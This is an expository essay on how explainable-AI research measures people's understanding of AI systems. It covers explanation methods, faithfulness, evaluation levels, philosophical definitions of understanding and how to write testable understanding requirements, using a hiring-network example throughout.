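# Measuring How Well People Understand AI Systems

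## What is being measured, and why it is hard to measure

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) research aims to make AI systems understandable to people. It mainly produces explanation methods, which are procedures that give information about why or how an AI system produces its outputs. Researchers use tests, questionnaires and experiments to try to find out whether this information helps people understand the system better. Some laws rest on the assumption that it does. For example, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires that people subject to automated decisions receive "meaningful information about the logic involved" (Kim, Maathuis and Sent, 2024, *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications*). A page of figures that the recipient cannot follow would probably not meet that requirement.

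Some AI models are simple enough to read. A person can follow a small decision tree from question to question until it ends in an output, and Kim and colleagues call this kind of model a white box. A deep neural network computes its output through a long series of arithmetic operations, using numbers called parameters that a training procedure has set automatically to fit past data. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, describe networks with hundreds of layers and millions of parameters, and current language models are far larger. Such a network is called a black box because, although an engineer can print out every parameter, nobody can tell from the printout why the network turned down one loan application and approved another. Organisations accept this opacity because black boxes usually predict better.

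*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) argues that explanations become useful when nobody can specify in advance everything a system should get right. For example, engineers cannot list every situation in which a complex system might fail, and a notion such as fairness may be too abstract to encode in full. The paper gives postal code sorting as a case where nobody needs an explanation, because mistakes do little harm or long use has shown that the system works.

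Hiring has both problems. Suppose a developer trains a neural network on a company's past hiring decisions so that it can rank job applicants. The network turns a few dozen facts from each application form, such as years of experience, qualifications and gaps in employment, into a score from 0 to 100. The hiring manager sees the ranked list and interviews the people who score 70 or more. A rejected applicant who scored 58 wants to know why. An auditor wants to know whether the network puts people who took parental leave at a disadvantage, and the developer wants to find and fix faults. All four need to understand the same network, but there is no reason to expect one explanation to suit them all. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) makes the same point about a regulator looking into a refused loan, a data scientist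 debugging a model and a manager using one to make a business decision.

### Kinds of explanation

A feature attribution gives each input a number for how far it pushed the output up or down. The best-known attribution method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), dates from 2016. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the rejected applicant's form, records the network's score for each, and fits a simple model that imitates the network on forms close to the original. The applicant might then see a bar chart with minus 9 for her employment gap and plus 4 for a professional certificate. *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (Mangold, Zietz and colleagues, 2025) describes LIME's output as too technical for many end users and better suited to developers. Attributions are nevertheless the kind of explanation that practitioners use most. In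 a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners reported in *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), 70.6% had worked with them.

Other methods produce rules. Anchors, a method from 2018, searches for a short if-then rule that predicts the output almost regardless of the other inputs. For the applicant, the rule might be that if the employment gap is longer than 18 months and the applicant has no university degree, the score is below 70.

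Prototypes are typical cases. The applicant would see two or three past applications that the network scored similarly to hers, and would have to work out what they have in common.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, she would have scored 71 if the gap had been under six months. This is useful to someone who wants a different result next time, but it leaves out how the rest of the form affected her score.

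If the company replaced its network with a language model, the model's written reasoning would also be available. Many language models write out steps towards an answer before giving it, in a text called a chain of thought. A chain of thought about an applicant can read like a colleague's memo, and a reader may well take it for a record of how the model reached its answer.

An explanation may not accurately reflect what the system computes. How accurately it does so is called its faithfulness. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) calls an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate to one another, even if it doesn't list every operation. One of the paper's examples is the sum 36 + 59. Researchers who traced the internal computation of the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku found that it reached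 the answer partly through something like a lookup table for numbers of about that size. But the model's own explanation described the schoolbook procedure of adding digits and carrying the one. Other kinds of explanation, such as attributions and rules, can also be unfaithful. LIME's simple model, for example, only approximates the network, and the approximation can be poor.

### Understanding the explanation, the output or the system

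The rejected applicant with her bar chart could understand three things. She could understand the explanation, so that she can read the chart and say that the gap counted against her. She could understand the output, and know why this form scored 58 and what would have changed the score. Or she could understand the system, and know how the network scores applications in general.

Researchers describe part of this distinction as "local" versus "global" understanding. *Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman et al., 2023) connects the question "What did it just do?" with local understanding and "How does it work?" with global understanding. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that local understanding serves someone who needs a justification for a particular decision, and global understanding serves someone looking for bias. On that view, the output is enough for the applicant but not for the auditor.

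Success with one of the three does not guarantee success with the others. If the chart is unfaithful, the applicant can read it perfectly and still be wrong about why she got her score. Even a faithful chart describes only how the network scores forms like hers, and the employment gap that lowered her score by nine points might not lower the score of an applicant with a doctorate. Similarly, a developer who knows well how the network generally behaves can still fail to understand a single score.

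Many studies nonetheless test one of these and draw conclusions about another. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, read 128 papers that had tested an explanation method with people. In many of them, participants were only asked whether they found the method explainable, or whether they preferred it to a plainly worse alternative. Their answers are about the explanation, and perhaps how much they liked it, but don't show whether anyone could account for an output or anticipate the next one. In their review *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) separate measures of an explanation's own qualities from measures of its effects on users.

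Even when only the explanation is being measured, the result depends on the reader. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues include the audience in their definition of explainability, arguing that whether an explanation makes something clear depends on who receives it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds a caution for recruiting participants: explanations that are clear to researchers who study the internals of models may be opaque to experts in the field where the model is used, and vice versa.

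### Inferring understanding from a score

Nobody can observe understanding directly. Social scientists call such a quality a construct, and they estimate it from things they can observe. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives the example of socioeconomic status, which researchers estimate from observable facts such as income. The estimate rests on assumptions about how those facts relate to the construct, and the assumptions can be wrong.

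Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues apply this way of thinking to AI. In their view, researchers cannot set or measure a model's interpretability directly. Instead, researchers infer it by varying factors such as how many inputs the model uses or whether its workings are visible, and recording outcomes such as how well people predict the model's output.

Their first experiment shows how much the results depend on which outcome is measured. In it, 1,250 participants recruited online estimated apartment prices in New York, most of them with the help of a model. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and participants either saw its formula or did not. Everyone who had a model saw the same apartments and the same predicted prices, so only the presentation differed. Participants first guessed what the model would predict, then saw the prediction, then gave their own estimate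 of the price. The last two apartments were unusual because they had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's predictions for them were far too high.

People who saw the formula of the two-input model were the best at guessing its predictions. They did not follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, although doing so would have made their estimates more accurate. People who saw a formula were also less likely to correct the model's mistakes on unusual apartments. A visible formula would therefore have seemed to help understanding if researchers had measured only the guesses, and to hurt it if they had measured only the corrections.

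An operationalisation is the concrete task or question researchers use to measure an abstract quality, and this experiment contained three. In a later experiment in the same series, the researchers added a note pointing out the odd apartments, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. Participants had apparently been overlooking the strange floor plans, perhaps because the formula gave them too much to read. Their poor scores probably had more to do with attention than with a poor grasp of the model.

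This is a problem of validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Reliability is a weaker requirement, since it means only that a person whose understanding has not changed should get about the same score on another day. Suppose the company quizzes its hiring manager by asking her to predict the network's scores for twenty new applicants. If every applicant in the quiz is either very strong or very weak, a manager who knows a lot about hiring and nothing about the network will do well every time. The quiz is reliable but has almost no validity as a test of understanding the network, because she can predict the scores by judging the applicants herself.

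*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), drawing on Jacobs and Wallach, lists several components of validity, and the quiz illustrates four of them. To have content validity, the quiz must cover everything relevant, including unusual applicants. It has convergent validity if managers who do well on it also do well on other tests of the same understanding. Its discriminant validity is in doubt if scores rise and fall with something else, such as skill at arithmetic. It has predictive validity if its scores predict something that matters, such as whether the manager notices a good applicant whom the network has ranked too low. Each kind of validity is a matter of degree, and a test that is valid for managers may not be valid for auditors.

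Much research asks people how well they understand instead of quizzing them. This captures perceived understanding, which can differ from measured understanding, or how well people perform on a task with a right answer. Hoffman and colleagues note that people may be satisfied with an explanation while their understanding is fragmentary or wrong.

### Three levels of evaluation

In 2017 Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that most claims about interpretability relied on a sense that you know it when you see it. They proposed sorting evaluations into three levels, based on who takes part and what the participants do, and researchers in the field still usually use these terms.

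In application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do the real task. For example, doctors diagnose patients with the system's help, or hiring managers draw up shortlists from real applications. Researchers then compare the results with and without the explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim also recommend comparing them with the results people get using explanations written by other people. They regard application-grounded evaluation as strong evidence of success because it directly tests what the system is built to do. However, it is slow and expensive, and it takes up busy experts' time.

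In human-grounded evaluation, lay people do simplified tasks meant to keep the essence of the real task. They might choose the better of two explanations. In forward simulation, they receive an explanation and a new input and predict the system's output. In counterfactual simulation, as Doshi-Velez and Kim first described it, they see an input with its output and say what would have to change to get a different output. In a common variant, they predict the output for a changed version of the input.

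Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers compute a stand-in for an explanation's quality, such as how faithful it is or how few inputs it mentions. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the stand-in, though they also allowed it for immature methods and for cases where experiments would be unethical. Such validation has proved difficult. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) compared standard computed measures of feature attributions with the experience of analysts who used the attributions. None of the measures was associated with greater clarity or confidence, and analysts were less confident with explanations that mentioned fewer inputs, although brevity is supposed to make explanations easier to understand. Clarity and confidence are perceptions, so the measures might still predict performance on a test.

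Together, recent counts of the literature give a fair idea of how studies divide, though they don't use exactly these three levels. Moshkovitz and colleagues examined 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 56% claimed to test faithfulness and 11% included a study with users. The percentages are approximate because a language model classified the papers, and the researchers agreed with 88% of the 25 answers they checked by hand. The count also leaves out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

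Suh and colleagues found a far lower share, with only 128 of 18,254 papers (0.7%) having tested an explanation method with people. This is probably an undercount, because they searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation" and so missed any paper that mentions its user study only in the main text. They note that even a tenfold correction would bring the share to only 7%. Some research reaches none of the three levels. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical ultrasound* reports that 280 of 387 studies in that specialty (72.4%) presented explanations without any identifiable evaluation of them.

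When people take part in evaluations, they are often not the people who would use the system. Mangold and colleagues reviewed 65 user studies and report the type of participant for 62. Of these, 31 included only lay people, 18 only domain experts, and 13 both. These figures don't show directly how many studies fall at each level, because lay people are the right participants for some products, such as smart-home software, and experts can be given artificial tasks. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes application-grounded evaluations of feature attributions as rare, but often the most useful for actual decisions.

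Existing user studies are also hard to combine. Of the 73 that Kim and colleagues reviewed, only 19 used an evaluation framework that at least one other study in the sample also used. Most of the rest devised their own way of testing whether an explanation had worked.

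## What counts as understanding an AI system

Any test of understanding relies on a definition of understanding, which researchers often leave unstated. A researcher who asks hiring managers to predict a network's scores is treating understanding as the ability to predict, while one who asks them to describe how the network works is treating it as something a person can put into words. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have proposed explicit definitions, some of which are much easier to turn into a test than others.

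### Philosophical accounts

Many philosophers hold that understanding something means grasping how its parts depend on one another. Páez (2020) quotes several versions of this idea in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. Linda Zagzebski writes of "grasping relations of parts to other parts", and John Greco writes of knowing "a system of dependence relations".

Páez contrasts this with merely knowing a fact. Someone who has often heard on television that greenhouse gases are warming the earth knows why it is warming. But he does not understand why, because he cannot say what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped or if a volcano erupted on the scale of Krakatoa. The rejected applicant is in the same position if the company has told her that her employment gap lowered her score but she does not know whether a shorter gap would have helped. Páez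 adds that nobody can answer such what-if questions about a single decision without knowing something about how the model works in general, so he regards understanding an output as understanding the system on a small scale.

Philosophers often describe grasping as a set of abilities, and an exam could test most of the abilities they list. *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) summarises several of these lists. According to Alison Hills, a person who understands why something is so can follow an explanation of it, restate it in her own words and draw conclusions about similar cases. Stephen Grimm adds the ability to answer questions about what would have happened in other circumstances. Henk de Regt adds making predictions and building scientific models. Catherine Elgin includes knowing how to use one's information,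 and *Understanding* (2026) applies her account to the safety assurance of automated systems.

Daniel Wilkenfeld instead argues that a person understands something if she has a suitable mental representation of it that she can manipulate in thought. This fits the intuition that a developer who has lost his voice still understands his network. The drawback is that two people could give identical test answers while picturing the network quite differently. Speith and colleagues set such accounts aside for practical reasons, without denying that they may capture something important about the nature of understanding.

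Researchers can still try to infer a person's mental model. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, describe two types of mental model using the example of a light switch. Someone with a functional model knows that flipping the switch turns on the bulb. Someone with a structural model knows that the switch closes a circuit, and can apply this to other circuits. Both would do equally well on a test about the switch itself, so to tell them apart, a researcher has to ask about something else, such as what happens if a wire is cut. The same is true of a hiring manager who has noticed that long employment gaps go with low scores and a developer who knows how the network combines a gap with everything else on the form.

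### Six kinds of ability

Speith and colleagues propose that researchers in explainable AI define understanding as abilities, and they give four criteria for a useful definition. It should make sense across disciplines, because the lawyers, computer scientists and psychologists who work together in this field need to mean the same thing by the word. It should cover the different kinds of understanding that different situations require. Researchers should be able to turn it into a measurement, so that they can test whether an explanation method has worked. And it should make clear how understanding contributes to the things society wants from AI, such as fairness. They distinguish between whether a system is fair and whether someone can find that out. Understanding mostly helps with finding out, though a developer who understands an unfair system is also better able to repair it.

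To support the first criterion, Speith and colleagues point to other fields that already describe understanding in terms of abilities. Teachers have long used Bloom's taxonomy, which in its revised form runs from remembering to creating. Researchers who study how people monitor their surroundings distinguish between perceiving what is there, comprehending it and predicting what will happen next. Speith and colleagues derive six clusters of abilities from such lists and illustrate them with a hiring system much like the one in the previous section.

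Recognising means grasping what a piece of information stands for. The hiring manager recognises an output if she knows that 58 is a score out of 100 and that it falls below the cut-off for an interview. This is enough for her to follow the network's recommendations without knowing how the network works. Recognising is not always easy, though, since many lay people could not read a table of correlations without help. Most studies take recognising for granted, and either recruit people who already know the format or explain it to participants beforehand.

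Assessing a system means judging correctly when something about it is inadequate or carries an unacceptable risk. Sometimes ordinary background knowledge is enough, as when an image classifier labels a person a gorilla. Fairness is usually harder to judge. An applicant who suspects discrimination may need to know which facts on her form lowered her score before she can tell whether the decision was acceptable.

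Predicting means anticipating, at least roughly, what the system will do. Speith and colleagues imagine a careers consultant who knows from experience that a certain applicant will rank well at a company using the system, and so encourages her to apply. The consultant does not need to know what causes the high ranking. Predicting also differs from assessing, because a manager can recognize an absurd score without having been able to foresee it.

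Intervening means acting on the system to achieve a goal. The applicant can do this from outside by including information that she knows will raise her score. A developer can change the network itself, for example to make it fairer. Someone who intervenes starts from the output she wants and works back to the changes that would produce it, rather than reasoning from an input to its likely output, as in prediction.

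Explaining an AI system means giving the causes of an output or describing how the system's parts work together. Explanations come in degrees. For a decision tree, a partial explanation might name education as an influential input, while a complete one would describe all the branching points, how they are arranged and how they lead to the output.

Designing a system means specifying which components it needs, how they fit together and how they produce results that meet the requirements. Training a black box does not count as designing, so the developer of the hiring network has not shown that he can design in this sense. A complete explanation of a system does amount to a design for it.

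Speith and colleagues arrange the clusters in a pyramid. Recognising is at the bottom, followed by assessing and predicting. Intervening and explaining share a level because explaining requires putting knowledge into words, while intervening may require technical skill instead. Designing is at the top.

The order is only a tendency, because the difficulty of an ability depends on what it is applied to. Assessing whether one score relied on a protected attribute, such as sex or race, may be easier than assessing whether the network is fair overall. People can also have a higher ability without a lower one. An engineer with no knowledge of recruitment might explain exactly how the network arrived at 58 without knowing whether 58 was a reasonable score. Researchers therefore cannot test one ability and assume that a participant has all the lower ones. A higher ability is also not always a better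 target, since an applicant who wants to contest a decision has little use for the ability to build the network.

Researchers have tested most of the other abilities in experiments, but Speith and colleagues knew of none that had tested designing. They think this is because designing is usually too hard for study participants. In practice, developers test it when they build a model that people can read, then check that it meets its requirements. Speith and colleagues can also imagine an experiment based on work in which researchers tried to reverse-engineer a neural network well enough to rebuild it by setting the connections between its artificial neurons by hand. Few people could take part, and a low score would be a poor measure of understanding for someone who only needs to use the system.

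Abilities meet the four criteria well, but this is partly because of how Speith and colleagues chose the criteria. A requirement that researchers be able to measure understanding in experiments already favours abilities over mental representations. Speith and colleagues say they were looking for a useful definition rather than trying to discover what understanding really is.

### Comprehension and enabledness

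*Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) treats ability as only one of two parts of understanding. This part, called enabledness, is knowing how to do or decide something. The other part, comprehension, is knowing that something is the case, which a person can normally put into words. Each can be shallow or deep, which gives a model with four fields.

One example is a short computer program that prints the song "99 Bottles". It sets a counter to 99, then runs a while-loop, which prints a verse with the current number and lowers the counter by one as long as the counter is above zero.

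| | Shallow | Deep |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Knows that the program prints the song and repeats while the counter is above zero | Sees that lowering the counter is what eventually stops the loop, notices that the program will print "1 bottles", and realises that a loop could also retry a failed download |
| Enabledness | Can make the song start at 77 or count down in twos | Can correct "1 bottles" by rearranging the lines and combining several loops |

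A beginner has shallow comprehension and shallow enabledness. A self-taught programmer may have deep enabledness but shallow comprehension, writing correct loops from long practice without being able to say much about why they are correct. The reverse, which educational psychologists call inert knowledge, happens especially in schools, where students can often recite principles they cannot use. Someone with deep comprehension and deep enabledness has what Buschmeier and colleagues call agency, and can use what she knows flexibly to reach her own goals.

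The fields have no sharp borders, and what counts as deep depends on the subject and the person's goal. Comprehension and enabledness also strengthen each other. In another of the paper's examples, a bank's website lets a customer ask why it turned down her loan and what would have changed the decision. She learns that small changes to several figures may do more than a large change to one, and by trying out further changes she gets better at predicting the result. Buschmeier and colleagues doubt that anyone could reach the deepest level of a complex skill through explanations while comprehending almost nothing.

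To measure comprehension and ability separately, they suggest giving people a task and then asking how they did it. Someone who succeeds but cannot explain why probably has shallow comprehension. But they concede that comprehension can be observed only through abilities, since explaining is itself an ability. In an experiment, then, their distinction is between tasks people carry out and questions they answer in words. The distinction is still useful, because a study that includes only one of these would miss either the self-taught programmer's weakness or the student's.

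The definitions of Speith and of Buschmeier and their colleagues can lead to different assessments of the same person. Suppose a careers consultant has learned by trial and error how to rewrite applications so that they score above 70, but cannot say why her changes work. An auditor who has studied the network closely can explain how it combines its inputs, but cannot tell an applicant what to change on her form. In the pyramid, the two have reached the same level, because intervening and explaining are on the same level. In the four-field model, they are in opposite corners, and neither has agency. A researcher who reports only the highest level each person reached would therefore hide the most important difference between them.

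The disagreement is sharper over people who rely on tools. Suppose a hiring manager answers applicants' questions by entering altered forms into an explanation program and reading out the results. Buschmeier and colleagues regard flexible use of outside resources, such as web searches, chatbots and coworkers, as a sign of deeper enabledness. Speith and colleagues worry about people who leave the intellectual work to a reliable explanation method and repeat its output, and they doubt that this counts as explaining. So whether the manager passes a test of understanding might depend on whether she may use the program during it. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) recommends that anyone who requires a person to understand a system specify in advance who must understand what, how deeply, with what permitted support, and what would count as evidence that they do.

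### Is an ability understanding, or only evidence of it?

A general objection to defining understanding as abilities is that people may be able to do the right things without understanding, as in the example of the manager and her program. *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (Bohlender and Köhl, 2019) gives the example of an engineer repairing a software bug. If she finds and repairs the bug after reading an explanation, this suggests that she understood it. But if a colleague gives her the corrected code, she can repair the bug just as well, even if she doesn't know what was wrong.

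People who are only guessing can also seem to predict well. A manager who tosses a coin to predict whether each of ten applicants will score at least 70 has about a 5% chance of getting eight or more right. With twenty applicants, her chance of getting sixteen or more right is about 0.6%. Asking more questions therefore makes a high score by luck less likely, but it doesn't rule out memorisation, because a manager who has memorised past applications and their scores will do well on any number of questions about them.

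Speith and colleagues reply that people who guess luckily or parrot an explanation are not predicting or explaining, so they never had these abilities. They advise researchers to have participants explain in their own words and make predictions for a range of altered cases. Buschmeier and colleagues likewise argue that rote learning cannot produce deep enabledness, which requires people to cope with unfamiliar situations.

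This reply deals with guessing and rote learning, but not with the harder case in which the careers consultant has noticed a real pattern in the network's scores and applies it correctly to new applicants without knowing anything about how the network works. For Speith and colleagues, that is enough for predicting. Páez would call it functional understanding, which he considers too limited, partly because a pattern that held in past data may stop holding. If a different kind of applicant starts to apply, the consultant cannot tell which of her rules will still work. Páez even says that trying out inputs and watching the results is not genuine what-if reasoning, which he thinks requires knowledge of how the model works. That seems too strict for a test, since people with and without such knowledge will give the same answers to many questions. A researcher can expect to see a difference only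 on unfamiliar cases.

People can also understand without being able to show it, because explaining requires language and intervening may require physical skill. An applicant may understand why she was rejected but explain it badly in her third language. The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that abilities are more plausibly a consequence of a system's interpretability than what that interpretability consists of, and the same could be true of understanding.

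Speith and colleagues grant that, on a demanding philosophical view, tests of abilities are "fallible proxies" for understanding. The concession is considerable, but it changes little for measurement because researchers have to infer understanding from scores anyway.

Krishnan goes further and proposes that researchers stop trying to define understanding and work directly on goals such as fairness. Speith and colleagues reply that different goals often depend on the same abilities, and that without a separate notion of understanding it is hard to say what explanations contribute. For example, a company's hiring might become fairer after it introduces explanations because its managers understand the network better, or because they know someone is watching.

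### Whether understanding needs accurate explanations

Suppose the applicant's bar chart simplifies what the network does, and so is partly false. If understanding is factive, meaning that everything it rests on must be true, she can't understand her score from that chart. Philosophers of science have traditionally applied this requirement to explanations, since otherwise discarded theories would still count as explaining things.

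Páez argues that explanations of black boxes cannot be true, so if only true explanations gave understanding, nobody could understand a network's decisions. But in other areas, simplifications seem to help people understand things. A subway map shows the wrong distances and puts tunnels in the wrong places, which makes it easier for passengers to find their way, but it still has to show the right lines, stations and intersections. Elgin calls such representations "true enough". They may be roughly true, or wrong only in irrelevant ways or about cases that nobody cares about. A representation that is true enough for one purpose may not be for another.

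The philosopher Duncan Pritchard offers a counterexample. If he believes that vandals burned down his house when the real cause was faulty wiring, he does not understand why it burned down. Páez replies with the example of an engineer who uses Newtonian physics to work out why a bridge collapsed. Newton's theory is strictly false, but it would be odd to say that the engineer cannot understand the collapse. The two cases are compatible if understanding an event allows errors about details but not about what made the difference to the outcome. Some philosophers similarly require only the central claims to be true.

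In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) develops this into a way of judging simplifications. The ideal gas law assumes that gas particles do not interact. They do, but at low pressure and high temperature their interactions hardly affect the relation between pressure, volume and temperature, so the false assumption helps people see what matters. At high pressure the interactions do matter, and physicists use other laws. Sullivan contrasts this with a 2021 Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, its makers assumed that nitrogen from roads spreads only five kilometres, but they let nitrogen from farms travel much further, so the model attributed too much of the pollution to farms. On the theory Sullivan adopts, a simplification succeeds if it distorts only things that make no difference to the result. She finds that leading attribution and counterfactual methods often fail this standard,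 so LIME cannot be defended just by pointing to good simplifications in physics.

Páez wants a simplified model to be as faithful as possible to the original, not just helpful, and he wants its makers to be completely open about its limits. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) similarly proposes that explanations in general can leave things out where necessary, as long as what remains is accurate. The hiring company could follow this advice by showing the applicant her three most important inputs and telling her that there are others.

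Some researchers think the field already gives too much weight to what people find convincing. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) distinguishes a justification, which gives good reasons for a decision, from an explanation, which gives the actual reasons. If a network gave a job applicant a high score because of her postcode, her ten years of relevant experience would justify an interview but would not explain the score. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) describes the resulting dilemma, in which explanations designed only to be faithful may be useless to people, while those designed only for people may have little to do with what the model did.

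Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, raise a more basic difficulty, because their argument applies even to explanations that describe the model's arithmetic correctly. It concerns suppressor variables, which are inputs that say nothing about the thing to be predicted but help a model remove noise from another input. Their simplest example is easy to translate into hiring. Suppose applicants sit an aptitude test, and the company hands out easier and harder versions at random. An applicant's mark equals her aptitude minus the difficulty of her version:

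mark = aptitude − difficulty

A model can then recover her aptitude exactly by adding the two inputs it has:

prediction = mark + difficulty

An applicant with an aptitude of 80 who sat a version with difficulty 15 gets a mark of 65, and the model predicts 65 + 15 = 80. If her version had had difficulty 5, her mark would have been 75 and the prediction still 80. Difficulty is unrelated to aptitude and does not affect the prediction, because it lowers the mark by the same amount that the model adds back. Yet the model gives difficulty as much weight as the mark. Haufe and colleagues report that many popular methods, including LIME and counterfactual explanations, treat such inputs as important. An applicant who saw "difficulty: plus 15" on a chart could easily conclude that the company favours people who sat hard versions, when the model is only correcting for their disadvantage.

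The model in this example is a white box that performs a single addition, so being able to read a model is not enough to avoid the mistake. The mistake matters in practice when an auditor finds that a hiring network gives weight to gender. The network may be using gender to predict job performance, or it may be removing the influence of gender from some other input. The auditor can't tell which without knowing how the inputs relate to one another in the training data, which most explanation methods leave out. The usual computed tests of faithfulness do not expose the problem, because removing the suppressor makes the model less accurate, and a method that ranks it as important therefore looks faithful.

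Haufe and colleagues want researchers to define, for each purpose, what a correct explanation would be, and to check methods against that definition before relying on them. They do not think human judgement is enough, because experts may reject a correct explanation that shows a pattern they didn't know about, or change their views to match an incorrect one. Páez also thinks the standard depends on the purpose, but asks how well a simplified model fits the black box and its intended user. A method could do well on both counts and still mislead the auditor about gender.

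Haufe and colleagues' argument is also partly about understanding the world, which is a different aim from understanding the system. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) distinguish understanding a model from using it to understand something else. They argue that even if a network predicted job performance perfectly, and a chart faithfully showed that it relied on years of experience, this would not show that experience makes people better at their jobs, because the two could merely be correlated. A test of how well people understand the network should not penalize them for not knowing what makes a good employee. The auditor's question about gender is harder to classify, because the answer depends on both the network and the data.

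For someone building a test, much of this dispute is about what to base the answer key on. A participant who correctly repeats a misleading chart passes if the researcher marks her answers against the chart, but may fail if the researcher marks them against the network's actual scores. People who learned from a useful simplification can still give the right answers when marked against the network, but the questions then have to include cases where the simplification gives the wrong answer, such as an applicant with a doctorate whose employment gap doesn't lower her score.

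A researcher can easily check an auditor's predictions by running the network. Answers to "why" questions are harder to check. To judge an auditor's answer about why the network gives weight to gender, the researcher has to know how gender relates to the other inputs and to job performance in the training data, and with real hiring records often nobody knows. Haufe and colleagues therefore recommend using artificial data in which the researchers have set these relations themselves, although they acknowledge that such data cannot reproduce everything about real cases.

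## Deciding who must understand what

The requirement "Hiring managers must understand the network" is too vague to test. Speith and colleagues object to the phrase "sufficient understanding" in connection with a draft of the European Union's AI Act, because what is sufficient depends on who needs to understand which aspect of the system, and why. A company that wants to test its managers has to answer those questions first, then choose an ability that would serve the purpose, a task that shows the ability, and a passing score.

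### Understanding as a means to an aim

People seldom want to understand an AI system for its own sake. *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) describes how explanations are meant to serve other aims. An explanation method provides information, a person who engages with it comes to understand the system better, and that understanding affects how far the aim is met. From more than 100 publications, Langer and colleagues collected 29 aims that explanations are supposed to serve, including fairness, safety, trust and legal compliance. Few of those publications had tested their claims that explanations help.

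The chain helps researchers work out why an explanation has failed. A company might give its managers bar charts to help them notice wrongly scored applicants, then find that the managers notice no more than before. The charts may be unfaithful, or the managers may not be able to follow them. Or the managers may understand the network well but have only two minutes for each application. Langer and colleagues expect time pressure, workload and stakes to affect both how much people learn from an explanation and how much that learning helps them. A researcher who counts only the applicants noticed cannot tell these causes apart. She also needs to test the managers' understanding, preferably under their usual workload.

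Langer and colleagues drew the distinction between a system being fair and someone being able to find that out, and they extend it to other aims. An aim is satisfied substantially if the system has the desired property, and epistemically if someone can know whether, and to what extent, it does. Explanations can help satisfy every aim epistemically, but often they do not directly help satisfy it substantially. For example, an auditor may discover from an explanation that the network penalises parental leave, but the discovery alone does not make the network fairer.

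Understanding is tied more closely to some aims than to others. A manager who wants to make her own decisions becomes more independent just by understanding the network's recommendations. But better understanding can also lower trust. As she learns more about when the network fails, she can better judge how far to trust it, and she may trust it less. A study that counted rising trust as success would record her better understanding as a failure.

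A requirement therefore has to state whether it concerns the network or the auditor. If the network must be fair, the company should test the network. If the auditor must be able to tell whether a network is fair, the company should test the auditor on both fair and unfair networks, because an auditor who calls every network unfair will be right about all the unfair ones.

Some aims conflict. An applicant may want to know why she did badly in a selection test, but Langer and colleagues point out that the answer could help later applicants game the test. They also cite an experiment in which extra information about an automated selection system made it seem more transparent but reduced people's acceptance of it. Whose aims count cannot be settled by testing people's understanding, so someone at the company has to decide.

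### Writing the requirement

The table below applies the steps to four people. The tasks and scores are examples, and a real company would have to set its own.

| Person | Purpose | Aspect of the system | Ability | Task | Sufficient score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected applicant | Get an interview next time | Her own score of 58 | Intervening | Alter her form so that it scores at least 70, using only changes she could make within a year | At least 80% of applicants succeed at the first attempt |
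| Hiring manager | Notice applicants whom the network has scored wrongly | The kinds of applicant for whom scores are unreliable | Assessing | Flag the wrong scores among 40 applications, 10 of which have a score that experienced recruiters agree is wrong | At least 8 of the 10 wrong scores flagged, and at most 3 of the other 30 |
| Auditor | Find out whether the network penalises parental leave | The effect of leave on scores across all applicants | Assessing | Examine eight versions of the network and say which penalise leave, without knowing how many do | All eight correct |
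| Developer | Repair faults | How the network handles each entry on the form | Intervening | Repair a planted fault that makes the network treat a missing date as a ten-year gap | The fault is gone on 200 new forms, and no unaffected score moves by more than two points |

The same explanation can be enough for one of these people and useless to another. A counterfactual explanation based on a shorter employment gap helps the applicant understand her rejection, but she cannot shorten a gap that is already over. *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Hashemi, Darejeh and Cruz, 2023) describes a 2018 method that considers only feasible changes and does not change fixed characteristics such as race. She might learn from it that a second professional certificate would have brought her to 71, and with that information she could pass her test.

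If the auditor received the same kind of explanation for every applicant, she would probably fail her test. Nobody can undo parental leave, so a method restricted to feasible changes would never mention it, even if leave lowered every parent's score by nine points. The auditor might read thousands of accurate statements about certificates without learning how leave affects scores. She would do better with a comparison of the network's scores for the same forms with and without leave, and information on how leave relates to the other inputs in the training data. That would give the applicant nothing to act on. The manager might need a warning that the network has seen few applicants with foreign degrees, and the developer might need to see how the software converts dates into numbers.

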